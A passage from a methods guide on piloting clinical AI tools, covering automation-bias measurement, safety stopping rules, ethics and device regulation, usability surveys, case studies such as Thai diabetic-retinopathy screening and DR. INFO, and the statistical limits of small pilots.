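If a doctor first estimates the risk at 20%, the tool says 40% and the doctor settles on 30%, the doctor has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the tool's figure, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the tool, and 1 means that they adopted its figure. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of GPs assessing cancer risk in which the average was about 0.54. The weight doesn't measure whether the doctor was right to change the estimate, so the team still has to compare weights between cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong.

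Recording a first judgement takes time, and committing to an answer may make doctors more careful than usual. A team can limit both problems by asking for a first judgement only in a random sample of visits.

Another method is to examine only the cases where the tool was wrong, but a raw count of how often clinicians agreed with it can mislead. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. The AI generated suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the AI was wrong, 55.8% of the diagnoses from doctors who could see its suggestion matched it. The figure was 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it, presumably because doctors and the AI make the same mistakes on hard cases. About 70% of the apparent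 deference would therefore have happened anyway. The remaining 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Overall, the AI raised diagnostic accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%.

A pilot with a comparison group can copy this design by logging the hidden advice, as Penda did. The reviewers who decide whether the tool was wrong should not know what it advised, or they may share the bias they are measuring. There will usually be few errors to study. If the tool errs in 10% of 300 visits, that gives 30 cases, and if doctors followed the wrong advice in half of them, the margin of error on that share is about 18 percentage points. Planting errors would produce more cases, but a team can do that only with practice cases, never with real patients.

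### The safety plan

A safety plan sets out what will make the team stop, who decides and what happens to patients in the meantime. It needs a rule for stopping a single use of the tool, like the four criteria in Boston, and another for stopping the whole pilot. One death or serious injury that the tool may have caused should pause the pilot. For less serious events, the team can set how many would lead to a pause.

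For example, a team might pause the pilot if reviewers find three seriously unsafe pieces of advice in the first 50 uses. If the true rate of such advice is 1%, the chance of a needless pause is about 1.4%. If the rate is 10%, the team would pause about 89% of the time. But at 5% it would pause only 46% of the time, so the tool would be more likely to pass than not. A team that finds 5% unacceptable needs a stricter rule or a longer first stage, and it can calculate these probabilities before the pilot starts.

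Planned pauses work best when the pilot can move to the next stage only after meeting set targets. Lizée and colleagues describe how Alan first offered Mo to its own employees, then to a small proportion of members under specially trained GPs, and finally to half of its members. Each stage lasted until Mo met targets for safety and stability. Utah's phases, as Healthesystems describes them, depend on the number of patients. Patient count alone is a weak reason to loosen supervision, because the error rate can still be too high when the 250th patient arrives.

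The team has to define which incidents staff should report, to whom and how fast. These should include near misses, delays caused by the tool and cases where it failed to flag a serious problem. Each report should record the version of the tool, what it displayed and what the clinician did. Utah requires Doctronic to send a monthly report of renewal requests, acceptances and refusals, with the supervising doctor's decisions. Staff can report only what they notice, so someone should also review a random sample of visits that produced no report.

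The people who judge the incidents should not depend on the tool's success. Large trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, an independent group that reviews results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping. A small pilot may need only an outside clinician and a statistician, as long as they can see the raw data and stop the study. Utah's AI prescribing pilot shows why it helps to settle their authority beforehand. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension. The AI policy office replied that doctors were reviewing every recommendation during the first phase, which addresses the concern only for that phase.

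Finally, the clinic needs a way to carry on when the tool fails. Alan ran Mo from 9 am to 11 pm within a service that doctors staffed from 7 am to midnight, so a GP could always take over. Failures are usually harder to handle when nobody notices them. If a warning system stops unnoticed, clinicians may take the absence of warnings to mean that all is well. The screen should show when the tool is off, and staff should rehearse working without it.

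### Ethics review and consent

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, checks whether a study's risks are reasonable and whether participants can make a free and informed choice about taking part. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A project that only aims to improve care in one clinic may count as quality improvement, which usually doesn't need the board's approval.

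In AI pilots, the boundary between research and service improvement is hard to draw, since a hospital may want both to improve its own service and to tell others whether the tool works. Random assignment, fixed outcome measures and a plan to inform a later trial all suggest that a project is research. An intention to publish doesn't decide the question by itself. The team should describe the project to the board and get a written decision before the project starts. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, the University of Pennsylvania's board decided that a survey of health professionals about AI-written replies was not research on human participants. A Madrid committee reached a similar view of the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, which involved no real patients, but only after the study had finished. If a tool will affect care, the team needs the decision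 beforehand.

The same safety plan makes sense whether a project is called research or quality improvement. A quality improvement project that switches a tool on for everyone in a hospital may expose far more patients to untested advice than a research pilot with 100 volunteers.

The Boston patients signed a consent form that covered the study. Alan's patients agreed on a dedicated screen to let a language model process their health data, and could choose to wait for a doctor instead. For research use of the data, the company relied on its privacy policy. A patient who taps a button to get a faster answer may not realise they are in an experiment. When the AI only advises the clinician, a board may accept a notice or waive consent if the risk is minimal and asking everyone would be impracticable. Since January 2024, US rules have also allowed such waivers in minimal-risk studies that the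 FDA regulates.

Clinicians may need to consent too. Vasey and colleagues reason that asking for their consent is logical because a study collects data about them, such as why they rejected the tool's advice. A record of who followed bad advice could embarrass doctors or harm their careers, and it is hard for them to refuse a study run by their employer. The team should therefore promise not to use the data for appraisals and let clinicians decline without explaining themselves to their manager.

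### When the tool counts as a medical device

In the United States, the team first has to find out whether the software falls under the decision-support exclusion in the FDA's 2026 guidance. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, and neither does a chatbot that advises patients directly.

If the tool is a device and the FDA has not authorised it for the use in question, the rules on investigational devices apply, even if the hospital calls the project quality improvement. The team then has three possible routes:

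- **Exempt:** some diagnostic tools qualify if they are non-invasive and clinicians confirm the result by an established method before relying on it.
- **Non-significant risk:** the ethics board approves the study, and the team must follow rules on consent, monitoring and records, but doesn't apply to the FDA.
- **Significant risk:** the FDA must approve an investigational device exemption, and the ethics board must approve the study, before the first patient takes part.

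The study's sponsor proposes the level of risk, the ethics board can disagree, and the FDA makes the final decision. Teams often argue that the risk is low because a doctor decides on the patient's care. Experiments on automation bias give the board good reason to ask how often doctors will catch the tool's mistakes.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, and has no general exclusion for software whose advice a doctor can check. A study to establish the safety or performance of a device without a CE mark (the sign that it meets EU requirements) normally counts as a clinical investigation. The sponsor must apply to the national authority, and an ethics committee must review the plan. The same applies to testing a CE-marked tool for a new purpose. The requirements are lighter if the team uses a CE-marked tool as its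 maker intended, though the team must notify the authority if the study adds invasive or burdensome procedures.

The EU's AI Act has a separate scheme for testing high-risk AI in real-world conditions before it goes on sale. It requires an approved plan, informed consent and the ability to reverse or disregard the AI's output, and it limits tests to six months, extendable once by another six. As adopted in 2024, the scheme covers a list of uses, including emergency patient triage. It does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device; that AI follows the device rules instead. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the scheme to such products, so a team should ask its national authority which version applies when it files.

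## How are workflow fit, usefulness and clinicians' feedback measured?

Clinicians may ignore a safe and accurate tool if it is slow, interrupts at the wrong moment or takes more checking than it is worth. A pilot team can look for these problems by checking the software's logs, watching people work, and using questionnaires and interviews. The opinions clinicians give in questionnaires and interviews often don't match what the logs and observers record them doing.

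### Usage logs

A tool can usually log each piece of advice it offers, whether the clinician opened it, what they did next and how long each step took. Suppose a tool runs in 1,000 visits and offers advice in 400 of them. Clinicians open the advice 240 times and change an order or prescription 96 times. Uptake, the share of advice opened, is 60%. Clinicians acted on 40% of the advice they opened, and an order or prescription changed in just under 10% of visits. The team should publish all four counts, because a developer would probably advertise only the 60%.

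Counting how many clinicians use a tool, instead of how often they use it, also overstates its use. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a study of an AI scribe among 332 physicians. Over eight weeks, the share of physicians using it rose from 15% to 50%, but the share of notes written with it rose only from 5% to 15%. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, 238 physicians had one of two scribes or neither. According to Lobentanzer, physicians given a scribe used it in about 30% to 34% of visits, and roughly 15% of them never tried it.

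A log can record that a doctor rejected the advice, but not why. A doctor who closed an alert after one second probably didn't read it, but one who closed it after thirty seconds may have been weighing the advice or talking to the patient. Some tools include a short menu of reasons for rejecting the advice, though a busy doctor may pick whichever option is quickest to click.

Logged times can mislead too. Records software often measures how long a note's window stays open, so a doctor who leaves it open while examining a patient seems to write slowly. Work can also move to another part of the day. Lobentanzer cites a study of 99 clinicians in which a scribe cut documentation time by about 46 seconds per patient, but the time clinicians spent on records after hours increased significantly.

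The length of a pilot can reverse its result. I.M. Matters (2025), a magazine of the American College of Physicians, reports on a scribe programme in 14 primary care practices. After-hours work was 32% above its starting level on day 10 and 42% below it on day 50. A team that stopped after two weeks could have concluded that the scribe increased after-hours work. The participants were volunteers, 66 of the 181 eligible clinicians, and had larger patient panels than the others, so they may have had more to gain from the scribe and been more patient with it.

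### Watching people work

Observers can see events that logs don't record, such as a nurse writing results on paper because the screen has frozen, or a doctor asking a colleague instead of waiting for the tool. They note how long people wait, what they do in the meantime and what the tool interrupts.

For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) had five trained observers sit in on 169 consultations in Singapore. Nine clinicians each worked one clinic session with the hospital's own AI scribe and one without. The observers timed how long the clinicians spent at the computer and how much of the consultation they spent looking at the patient.

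With the scribe, time at the computer fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, and eye contact rose from 70% to 77% of the consultation. Total time per patient barely changed, from 13.7 minutes without the scribe to 13.2 with it, a difference that could be chance. The drop in computer time therefore doesn't justify booking more patients into each session.

People behave differently when watched, and Tan and colleagues asked clinicians to finish their notes straight away so that observers could time them. They also chose only experienced users, who had written at least 30 notes with the scribe in the previous three months, and let them decide which sessions to compare. The results therefore probably show the scribe near its best. Even so, the 15% saving is far below the 69% in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated visits.

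### Eye screening in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known observational study of this kind and still the clearest example of why researchers should observe these tools in use. It reports what happened when nurses in Thailand used Google's AI for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness if not caught early. In the laboratory, the AI had detected the condition in photographs of the eye with over 90% accuracy.

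Before the AI was introduced, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks. Replies usually took another one to two weeks. The AI was meant to give an answer in under ten minutes. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics, where they watched the screening and interviewed nurses.

The AI was designed to reject poor-quality photographs, and the researchers found that clinics produced a lot of them. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the AI rejected more than a fifth of the images. Under the study's rules, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking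 or editing the pictures.

The clinics also had to send the images over the internet, which was slow in several of them. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning. Clinics saw between 30 and 200 patients on a screening day, according to *AI-enhanced rapid diagnostic testing platform for mass opisthorchiasis screening*. At five patients an hour, even 30 would take six hours.

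Some nurses also said in the interviews that they were frustrated that doctors dismissed their readings of the images. "They don't believe us," one said. They hoped the AI's results would support their readings, a benefit that no accuracy test would have measured.

In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the team changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records, and a patient travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary.

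Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, later reported results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The AI detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked each image, and raised about as many false alarms. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure includes referrals for disease, poor vision and rejected images, so it doesn't show how much the new procedure helped.

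AI tools that screen for diabetic retinopathy are now in routine use. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* reports that the company's model has supported more than 600,000 screenings, and partners in India and Thailand aim to provide 6 million over ten years. According to *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Spanish hospital uses its own AI because commercial products did not meet its requirements, and has screened patients with it for more than three years.

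Researchers still tend to leave out images the AI cannot grade, which caused the trouble in Thailand. *From validation to public health impact* cites a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies in which AI detected 94% of cases needing referral, but only among images it could grade. If it rejected a fifth of the images from such patients, it would detect about 75% of all cases (0.94 × 0.80), and detection of the rejected cases would depend on how the clinic handled them. Veeva's *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand* describes a planned comparison of AI with manual screening in 34,500 people, which may help.

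### Scoring usability and workload

A team can write its own survey questions, but a standard questionnaire lets it compare its results with those of other studies. AI pilots probably use the System Usability Scale and the NASA Task Load Index most often.

John Brooke devised the System Usability Scale (SUS) in 1986. It has ten statements, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, for example that the system was easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. The team scores each answer from 0 to 4, so that a higher number is always better:

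- for odd-numbered statements, subtract 1 from the rating;
- for even-numbered statements, subtract the rating from 5;
- add the ten results and multiply by 2.5.

Suppose a nurse rates the odd statements on the System Usability Scale 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 and the even ones 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2. Subtracting 1 from each odd rating, and each even rating from 5, gives 14 points for each set. Multiplying the total of 28 by 2.5 gives a score of 70 out of 100. The average across many products is about 68, so 70 is ordinary. It does not mean that the tool is 70% usable or that 70% of people liked it.

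Small pilots can't measure a System Usability Scale (SUS) score precisely. If 12 clinicians give a tool an average score of 70, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57 to 83, or from poor to very good. The SUS also covers only ease of use, so a tool that gives wrong advice on a clear, quick screen can score very well.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), published in 1988, measures how demanding a task felt. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high number is bad on all six. For each of the 15 possible pairs of items, participants then pick the one that contributed more to their workload. An item's weight is the number of times they pick it.

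| Item | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Frustration | 45 | 2 | 90 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 875 |

The weighted score for this invented doctor is 875 ÷ 15, or about 58. Many teams skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average, called the raw TLX, which here is 270 ÷ 6, or 45. The same answers give scores 13 points apart, so a study that doesn't name its version is hard to compare with others. Publishing the six ratings also helps, because an AI tool could cut effort and raise frustration by the same amount, leaving the overall score unchanged.

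Clinicians tend to be polite in surveys, especially about a tool that their employer chose or a colleague helped to build. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that all 36 Penda clinicians who answered the survey about AI Consult said it improved care, but more than a third of those who had the tool did not answer. The Boston team was missing a similar share of its clinician surveys. People who have given up on a tool are probably the least likely to answer.

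Clinicians' own estimates of time saved are particularly weak evidence. In *The Daily Dose* (2026), radiation oncology clinicians received a daily summary written by a language model and estimated how much time it saved them. The researchers added up the midpoints of their answers, so "10 to 20 minutes" would count as 15, and got about 560 minutes a day. They advise caution about this total, and perceived time savings did not always correspond to less time spent reviewing records.

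### Interviews

Interviews are the best way to find out why clinicians did what the logs recorded. They work better when the interviewer asks about a real event, such as "On Tuesday you closed this alert after four seconds. What was happening?" The answer may be that the patient was already on the drug, or that the doctor closes every alert in the last hour of a shift. A general question such as "Do you find the alerts useful?" is more likely to get a polite yes. The team should interview clinicians who stopped using the tool or never started, as well as its keenest users.

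Zhu and colleagues used interviews to explain why their risk-prediction tool, AICare, made tasks feel easier without making clinicians any quicker. The interviews and click logs suggest that clinicians spent time checking the AI's reasoning against their own. When the AI disagreed with them but showed plausible evidence, some reconsidered their own judgement and did not lose trust in the tool.

Interviewees are not always right about their own reasons, and a vivid story can get more weight in a report than many dull ones. To limit the influence of vivid stories, two people should separately sort the comments into themes, compare results and count how many interviewees raised each theme. The counts still describe only the people who agreed to be interviewed.

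### When the sources disagree

Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians who had started to use an AI scribe. The researchers asked whether their documentation time had fallen and compared the answers with the logs. Of the physicians, 86.5% thought it had. But the physicians who believed they had saved time were no more likely than the others to have done so. (The odds ratio linking belief to logged change was 0.975, where 1 means no link, and p = 0.144.)

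The logs showed that, on average, documentation time fell by about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of visits in which a physician used the scribe. A doctor who used it in half of all visits would save about two and a half minutes an hour, or 20 minutes in an eight-hour clinic. Most of the saving went to the physicians who had been slowest at writing notes. The logs did not measure how much better most physicians felt about the work, but a survey alone would have suggested that nearly everybody benefited.

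Two and a half minutes is hard to notice, so the physicians may have been reporting relief at typing less. That matters if the aim is to reduce burnout, but it does not make room for more appointments. Sixteen experienced software developers made a larger mistake in a trial from early 2025, also in Lobentanzer's review. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%.

Measuring usefulness by how little clinicians edit misses the time they spend checking. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and changed only about 8% of the text. They did not report a significant saving in time, because they were still responsible for the reports and had to check all of the text.

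Researchers should decide before a pilot which data source will answer each question. In the Los Angeles trial, for example, the main outcome was logged time in notes, and questionnaires measured burnout and workload, according to HealthDay's *AI-Based Ambient Scribes May Reduce Physician Documentation Time, Burnout* (2025).

### DR. INFO, a pilot built on ratings

DR. INFO is an AI assistant that answers doctors' questions by searching medical databases and journals and citing what it finds. It has no access to patients' records. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in Portugal in October 2025. The 29 volunteers (25 physicians and 4 medical students) used the tool on five working days within two weeks. The pilot had no comparison group.

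Every day, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the tool had saved them time and whether it had helped their decisions. At the end, they said how likely they were to recommend it, from 0 to 10, and what they liked most and least. The average rating was 4.27 for saving time (95% confidence interval 3.97 to 4.57) and 4.16 for helping with decisions (3.86 to 4.45).

Participants filled in 90 of a possible 145 daily forms. Twenty-seven people answered on the first day and 12 on the fifth. The ratings hardly changed over the five days, but only ten people rated the tool every day, too few to detect anything except a large change.

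The final question produced a Net Promoter Score, a marketing measure equal to the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. Of the 16 people who completed the final form, 13 gave a 9 or 10 and nobody gave less than 7, for a score of 81. Corga da Silva and colleagues also calculated how much the 13 people who did not complete the form could have changed the score, which more pilots should do. If all the non-responders had answered 7 or 8, the score would have been 45 (13 ÷ 29). If they had all answered 6 or less, it would have been zero.

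The written comments are more useful than the ratings. Eight of the 16 complained that the tool was slow, six that its answers were too general and four that it had trouble understanding their questions. The company says it has since worked on the speed. It could presumably have logged how long each answer took, to show whether the complaints came from a few very slow replies or a general delay.

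Nobody checked whether the answers were medically correct, which Corga da Silva and colleagues call the most significant limitation. A doctor can be pleased with a quick, confident answer that is wrong. All the volunteers who described their habits already used decision-support tools at least weekly. The pilot therefore gives good reason to believe that keen users will like DR. INFO for a week, but little evidence about how anyone else would respond.

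### From a complaint to a change

When clinicians complain about a tool, the team has to find the cause. "The alerts are useless" could mean that the alerts are wrong, late or too frequent. The table lists some typical complaints with possible causes, though any of them could have another cause.

| Complaint | Likely cause | How to check | Change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't tell what it wants me to do | Wording | Ask a few clinicians to read the alert and say what they would do | Put the action first |
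| It tells me what I've already decided | Timing | Compare the times of the alert and the order | Show the alert earlier |
| It never stops | Threshold | Count alerts per visit and the share that were right | Raise the threshold and track the cases it now misses |
| It asks for things I've already done | Missing data | Look for the information elsewhere in the record | Connect that part of the record, or turn off the alert |
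| I don't believe it | Distrust | Ask which case caused the doubt and check whether the tool was wrong | Fix the fault, or show the evidence behind the advice |

Early in the AICare project, clinicians rejected single risk scores because a score didn't show how the patient's illness had developed. The team instead chose a model that could plot risk over time, so that doctors could check it against the patient's history.

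The team then changes one thing and measures again, using a measure it chose beforehand. Suppose doctors act on 30% of 150 alerts, then on 42% of the next 150 after the team moves the alert earlier. The improvement is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 23, and the interval would be wider if most of the alerts went to a few doctors. If the team had also reworded the alert that week, it would not know which change had worked. The team fixes safety faults immediately, even if this means making more than one change at once.

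Small teams often repeat this cycle much faster. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a pilot in palliative care, resident physicians rated each AI-written note for accuracy, organisation and usefulness, edited their instructions to the AI, and tried the new version on the next patient. This suits a tool that each doctor can adjust. But a single better note could result from either better instructions or a simpler patient. The pilot's results were mixed.

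A fall in complaints is weak evidence of success, because people also stop complaining when they stop using the tool. The team should track both complaints per hundred uses and uptake. It should also tell clinicians what it changed in response to their comments, or they will have little reason to send more.

### Who should collect the feedback

The nine people who wrote the DR. INFO paper all work for or advise Synduct, the company that makes the tool, and five of them founded it. One person sorted the comments into themes. The paper discloses this, and it treats missing answers more strictly than many independent studies do. But participants may hold back criticism if they know that the people asking also built the tool, and with only one person sorting the comments, there is no second person's sorting to compare.

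When a developer runs the pilot, someone outside the company should write the questions, conduct the interviews and analyse the answers. This could be a university group, or a hospital's quality department if it did not choose the tool. At the Singapore hospital that built its own scribe, surveyors from the patient experience office questioned the patients. This put some distance between the patients and the developers, but the surveyors and developers worked for the same hospital, and doctors could exclude patients they considered unsuitable.

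The clinicians' own managers should not collect the feedback, because clinicians may find it awkward to tell the person who recruited them that the tool is no good. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a survey study at six American health systems, the systems' digital health leaders recruited the volunteers.

The evaluator should give each participant a code at the start and keep the list that links codes to names. Anonymous forms encourage honesty, but nobody can match them to the logs. Names can be unreliable too, and the DR. INFO team had to sort out 31 names that belonged to 29 people. With codes, the evaluator can compare each doctor's feedback with their logs and share the findings with the developer without names.

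The developer still needs to hear about faults directly, since an engineer can't wait a month to learn that the tool has stopped working. Faults can go through a separate channel, provided the evaluator receives a copy of every message. The contract should also give the evaluator the complete logs and the right to publish without the developer's approval.

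## What can a pilot establish, and what can it not?

Even with complete logs and an outside evaluator, a pilot can answer only some questions. *Pilot Studies*, guidance from NCCIH, the US government's research centre for complementary medicine, says a pilot can answer "Can I do this?" but not "Does this intervention work?"

The University of Wisconsin answered questions of the first kind by piloting the AI scribe Abridge before its trial, with 20 clinicians and 8,527 visits between June and October 2024. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* reports that the scribe worked inside the hospital's records system and that the typical clinician used it for about 65% of eligible notes. Professional coders found the fault in the diagnosis codes by checking 797 visits, and the team fixed it within a month. The coders spent 598 hours on this kind of checking, far too many to repeat with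 the trial's 66 clinicians, so the team built a language model to pick out the notes that most needed a coder. The team also opened a waiting list for interested clinicians, and the trial filled its places and started on schedule.

Small studies are good at finding common faults. If a fault affects one visit in 20, the chance that it turns up at least once in 100 visits is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. If it affects one visit in 50, the chance is still 87%. But someone has to be looking for the fault, as Wisconsin's coders were.

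### Harms too rare to appear

The same arithmetic works against a pilot when a harm is rare. Suppose a tool harms a fraction p of patients, and that harm to one patient doesn't affect the chance of harm to another. Each patient escapes with probability 1 − p, so all n patients escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If nobody in the pilot came to harm, the highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

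(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. There is also a shortcut. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and drug regulators now expect companies to apply it to side effects not seen in their trials.

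| Patients, none harmed | Highest rate still compatible | Chance of missing a harm that strikes 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A pilot of 100 patients has about a 90% chance of missing a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000. If all 40,000 patients of the Boston practice that hosted AMIE used a tool with that rate of harm once, it would harm about 40 of them.

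The rule also applies to subgroups, where the limits are much looser. About 38 of the Boston participants were 50 or older. Supervisors stopped none of their chats, but the true rate of stops in that age group could still be as high as about 8%.

Recording zero harms also means little if nobody looked hard for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If staff would notice only half of the harms, the upper limit on the harm rate for 100 patients doubles to 6%. If a tool leads a doctor to miss a cancer, it may take a year for anyone to discover the mistake, long after most pilots have ended.

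NCCIH counts safety testing among the misuses of pilots, because a small study can detect only extreme problems, such as a death or repeated serious events. This is true of harm, but the warning could discourage teams from counting mistakes, which are much more common. Suppose a tool gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 50 visits, and 1 in 20 of those mistakes harms the patient, so that harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 visits. A pilot with 100 visits would probably record no harm, but on average it would record two dangerous mistakes, which is enough to concern a careful team.

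Close supervision also hides how risky a tool would be on its own. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of chats and the supervising doctor catches 95% of it, the advice reaches patients in 0.1% of chats. Without the doctor, it would reach them in 2%, twenty times as often. The lack of safety stops in Boston is therefore evidence only about AMIE under an internist's supervision.

### Why small studies misjudge the benefit

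Suppose doctors spend 10 minutes on a note on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes between doctors, and an AI scribe truly saves them one minute per note. A pilot compares 20 doctors who have the scribe with 20 who don't. The standard error of the difference is 5 × √(2 ÷ 20), or about 1.6 minutes. If many teams ran this pilot, 95% of them would get a result between 2.1 minutes slower and 4.1 minutes faster. About a quarter would find that the doctors with the scribe were slower than those without it.

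Selecting the promising results exaggerates the saving. A saving in this pilot is statistically significant only if it is at least 3.1 minutes, three times the true figure. About 9% of such pilots would reach that threshold, and their average saving would be 3.8 minutes. A company that ran the pilot at ten hospitals and advertised the best result would, on average, advertise a saving of 3.4 minutes. This would happen even if every pilot were run honestly, because selection favours results that chance has inflated.

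Selection can also happen inside a single study. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency* gave the scribe DAX Copilot to 25 clinicians and afterwards sorted them by how often they had used it. The largest differences were among the seven heaviest users, who spent 1.4 minutes less on each note. That could easily be chance (p = 0.38), or selection, since people tend to keep using a tool that suits them. Another pilot, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, reported a saving of 13.6 minutes a day from logs, but it analysed only the logs of the 45 heavy users among its 79 participants.

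Many teams use the effect they saw in a pilot to calculate the sample size for the main trial, sometimes because a review committee requires it. Kraemer, Mintz and colleagues (2006), in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations*, warn that teams will most likely abandon studies worth doing and make the others too small. Both happen in the scribe example. The quarter of teams that saw a slowdown would probably give up. A team that saw a saving of 3.8 minutes would calculate that it needed about 28 doctors per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting the true saving of one minute would take about 390 per group, and with 28 the chance is only about 12%. The trial would probably miss the real saving, and people would conclude that the scribe doesn't work.

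NCCIH recommends designing the trial around the smallest difference that would matter to patients or clinicians. The Wisconsin team did roughly this. It chose an effect it considered meaningful and took the variation in clinicians' well-being from an earlier staff survey with 1,091 responses, so it didn't need the pilot to estimate the scribe's benefit.

Kraemer and colleagues object only to using pilots for this calculation. Other statisticians see some value in a pilot's estimate of benefit, as long as the team reports it as a range. Lee, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials*, suggest comparing the confidence interval with the smallest worthwhile difference, and using intervals of 85% or 75%, narrower than the usual 95%. They advise against testing pilot results for statistical significance, though a survey they cite found such tests in 21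 of 26 pilots.

In one example, the first 40 patients in a trial of special clinics for leg ulcers were analysed as if they had been a pilot. After three months, 31 of the 40 had complete data, and those who attended the clinics scored 12.8 points higher on a 100-point scale of general health (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 26.6). The smallest worthwhile difference was 5 points. The 95% interval includes both no benefit and a large one, but the whole 75% interval lies at or above about 5, which would have encouraged a team to go ahead. In the full trial, the difference at twelve months was 3.3 points and could have been due to chance.

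Some of that drop may be real, because the clinics' benefit could have faded between months three and twelve. But the 95% interval contained the eventual 3.3 and the 75% interval did not, so the example makes it hard to justify favouring narrower intervals just because others do. If even a wide interval falls entirely below the smallest saving worth paying for, the team can stop without running a trial.

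### Better notes and better health

Most pilots measure process outcomes, such as errors in the notes, because measuring patient outcomes takes too long or needs too many people. Lee and colleagues give three conditions for using an indirect measure in place of a patient outcome. There must be a plausible link between the two, the measure must predict the outcome, and trials must have shown that treatments which improve the measure also improve the outcome. Note quality probably doesn't meet the third condition. A doctor may have given a patient good advice without writing it down, so a tool that adds it to the record improves only the note. A tool may also prompt a correct prescription that the patient can't afford.

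*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of judging a large language model (LLM) that commented on care plans. The study ran at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025, with 660 patients and 21 community health workers. These workers hold a three-year diploma, and in understaffed public clinics they may be the only provider a patient sees.

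Each patient saw a health worker, who wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. The language model gave feedback through the records system, and the worker then wrote a second version. Neither version affected care, because a physician examined the patient independently and decided on the treatment. That physician later rated both versions without being told which one was written with the AI's help. The researchers also offered extra tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, as a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Academic doctors who had never met the patients rated the written plans for 59 of them.

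In response to the advice, the workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. Judges disagreed about whether the plans improved.

| Judge | Sample | Difference with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The health workers | 642 visits | They said the AI helped them give better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic doctors reading the plans | 59 patients, two doctors each | 15.8 points fewer plans with an error (from 63.4%) |
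| Physicians who had examined the patients | The same 59 patients | 3.6 points fewer (from 93.2%), which could be chance |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 450 patients | 0.9 points fewer (from 64.2%), which could be chance |
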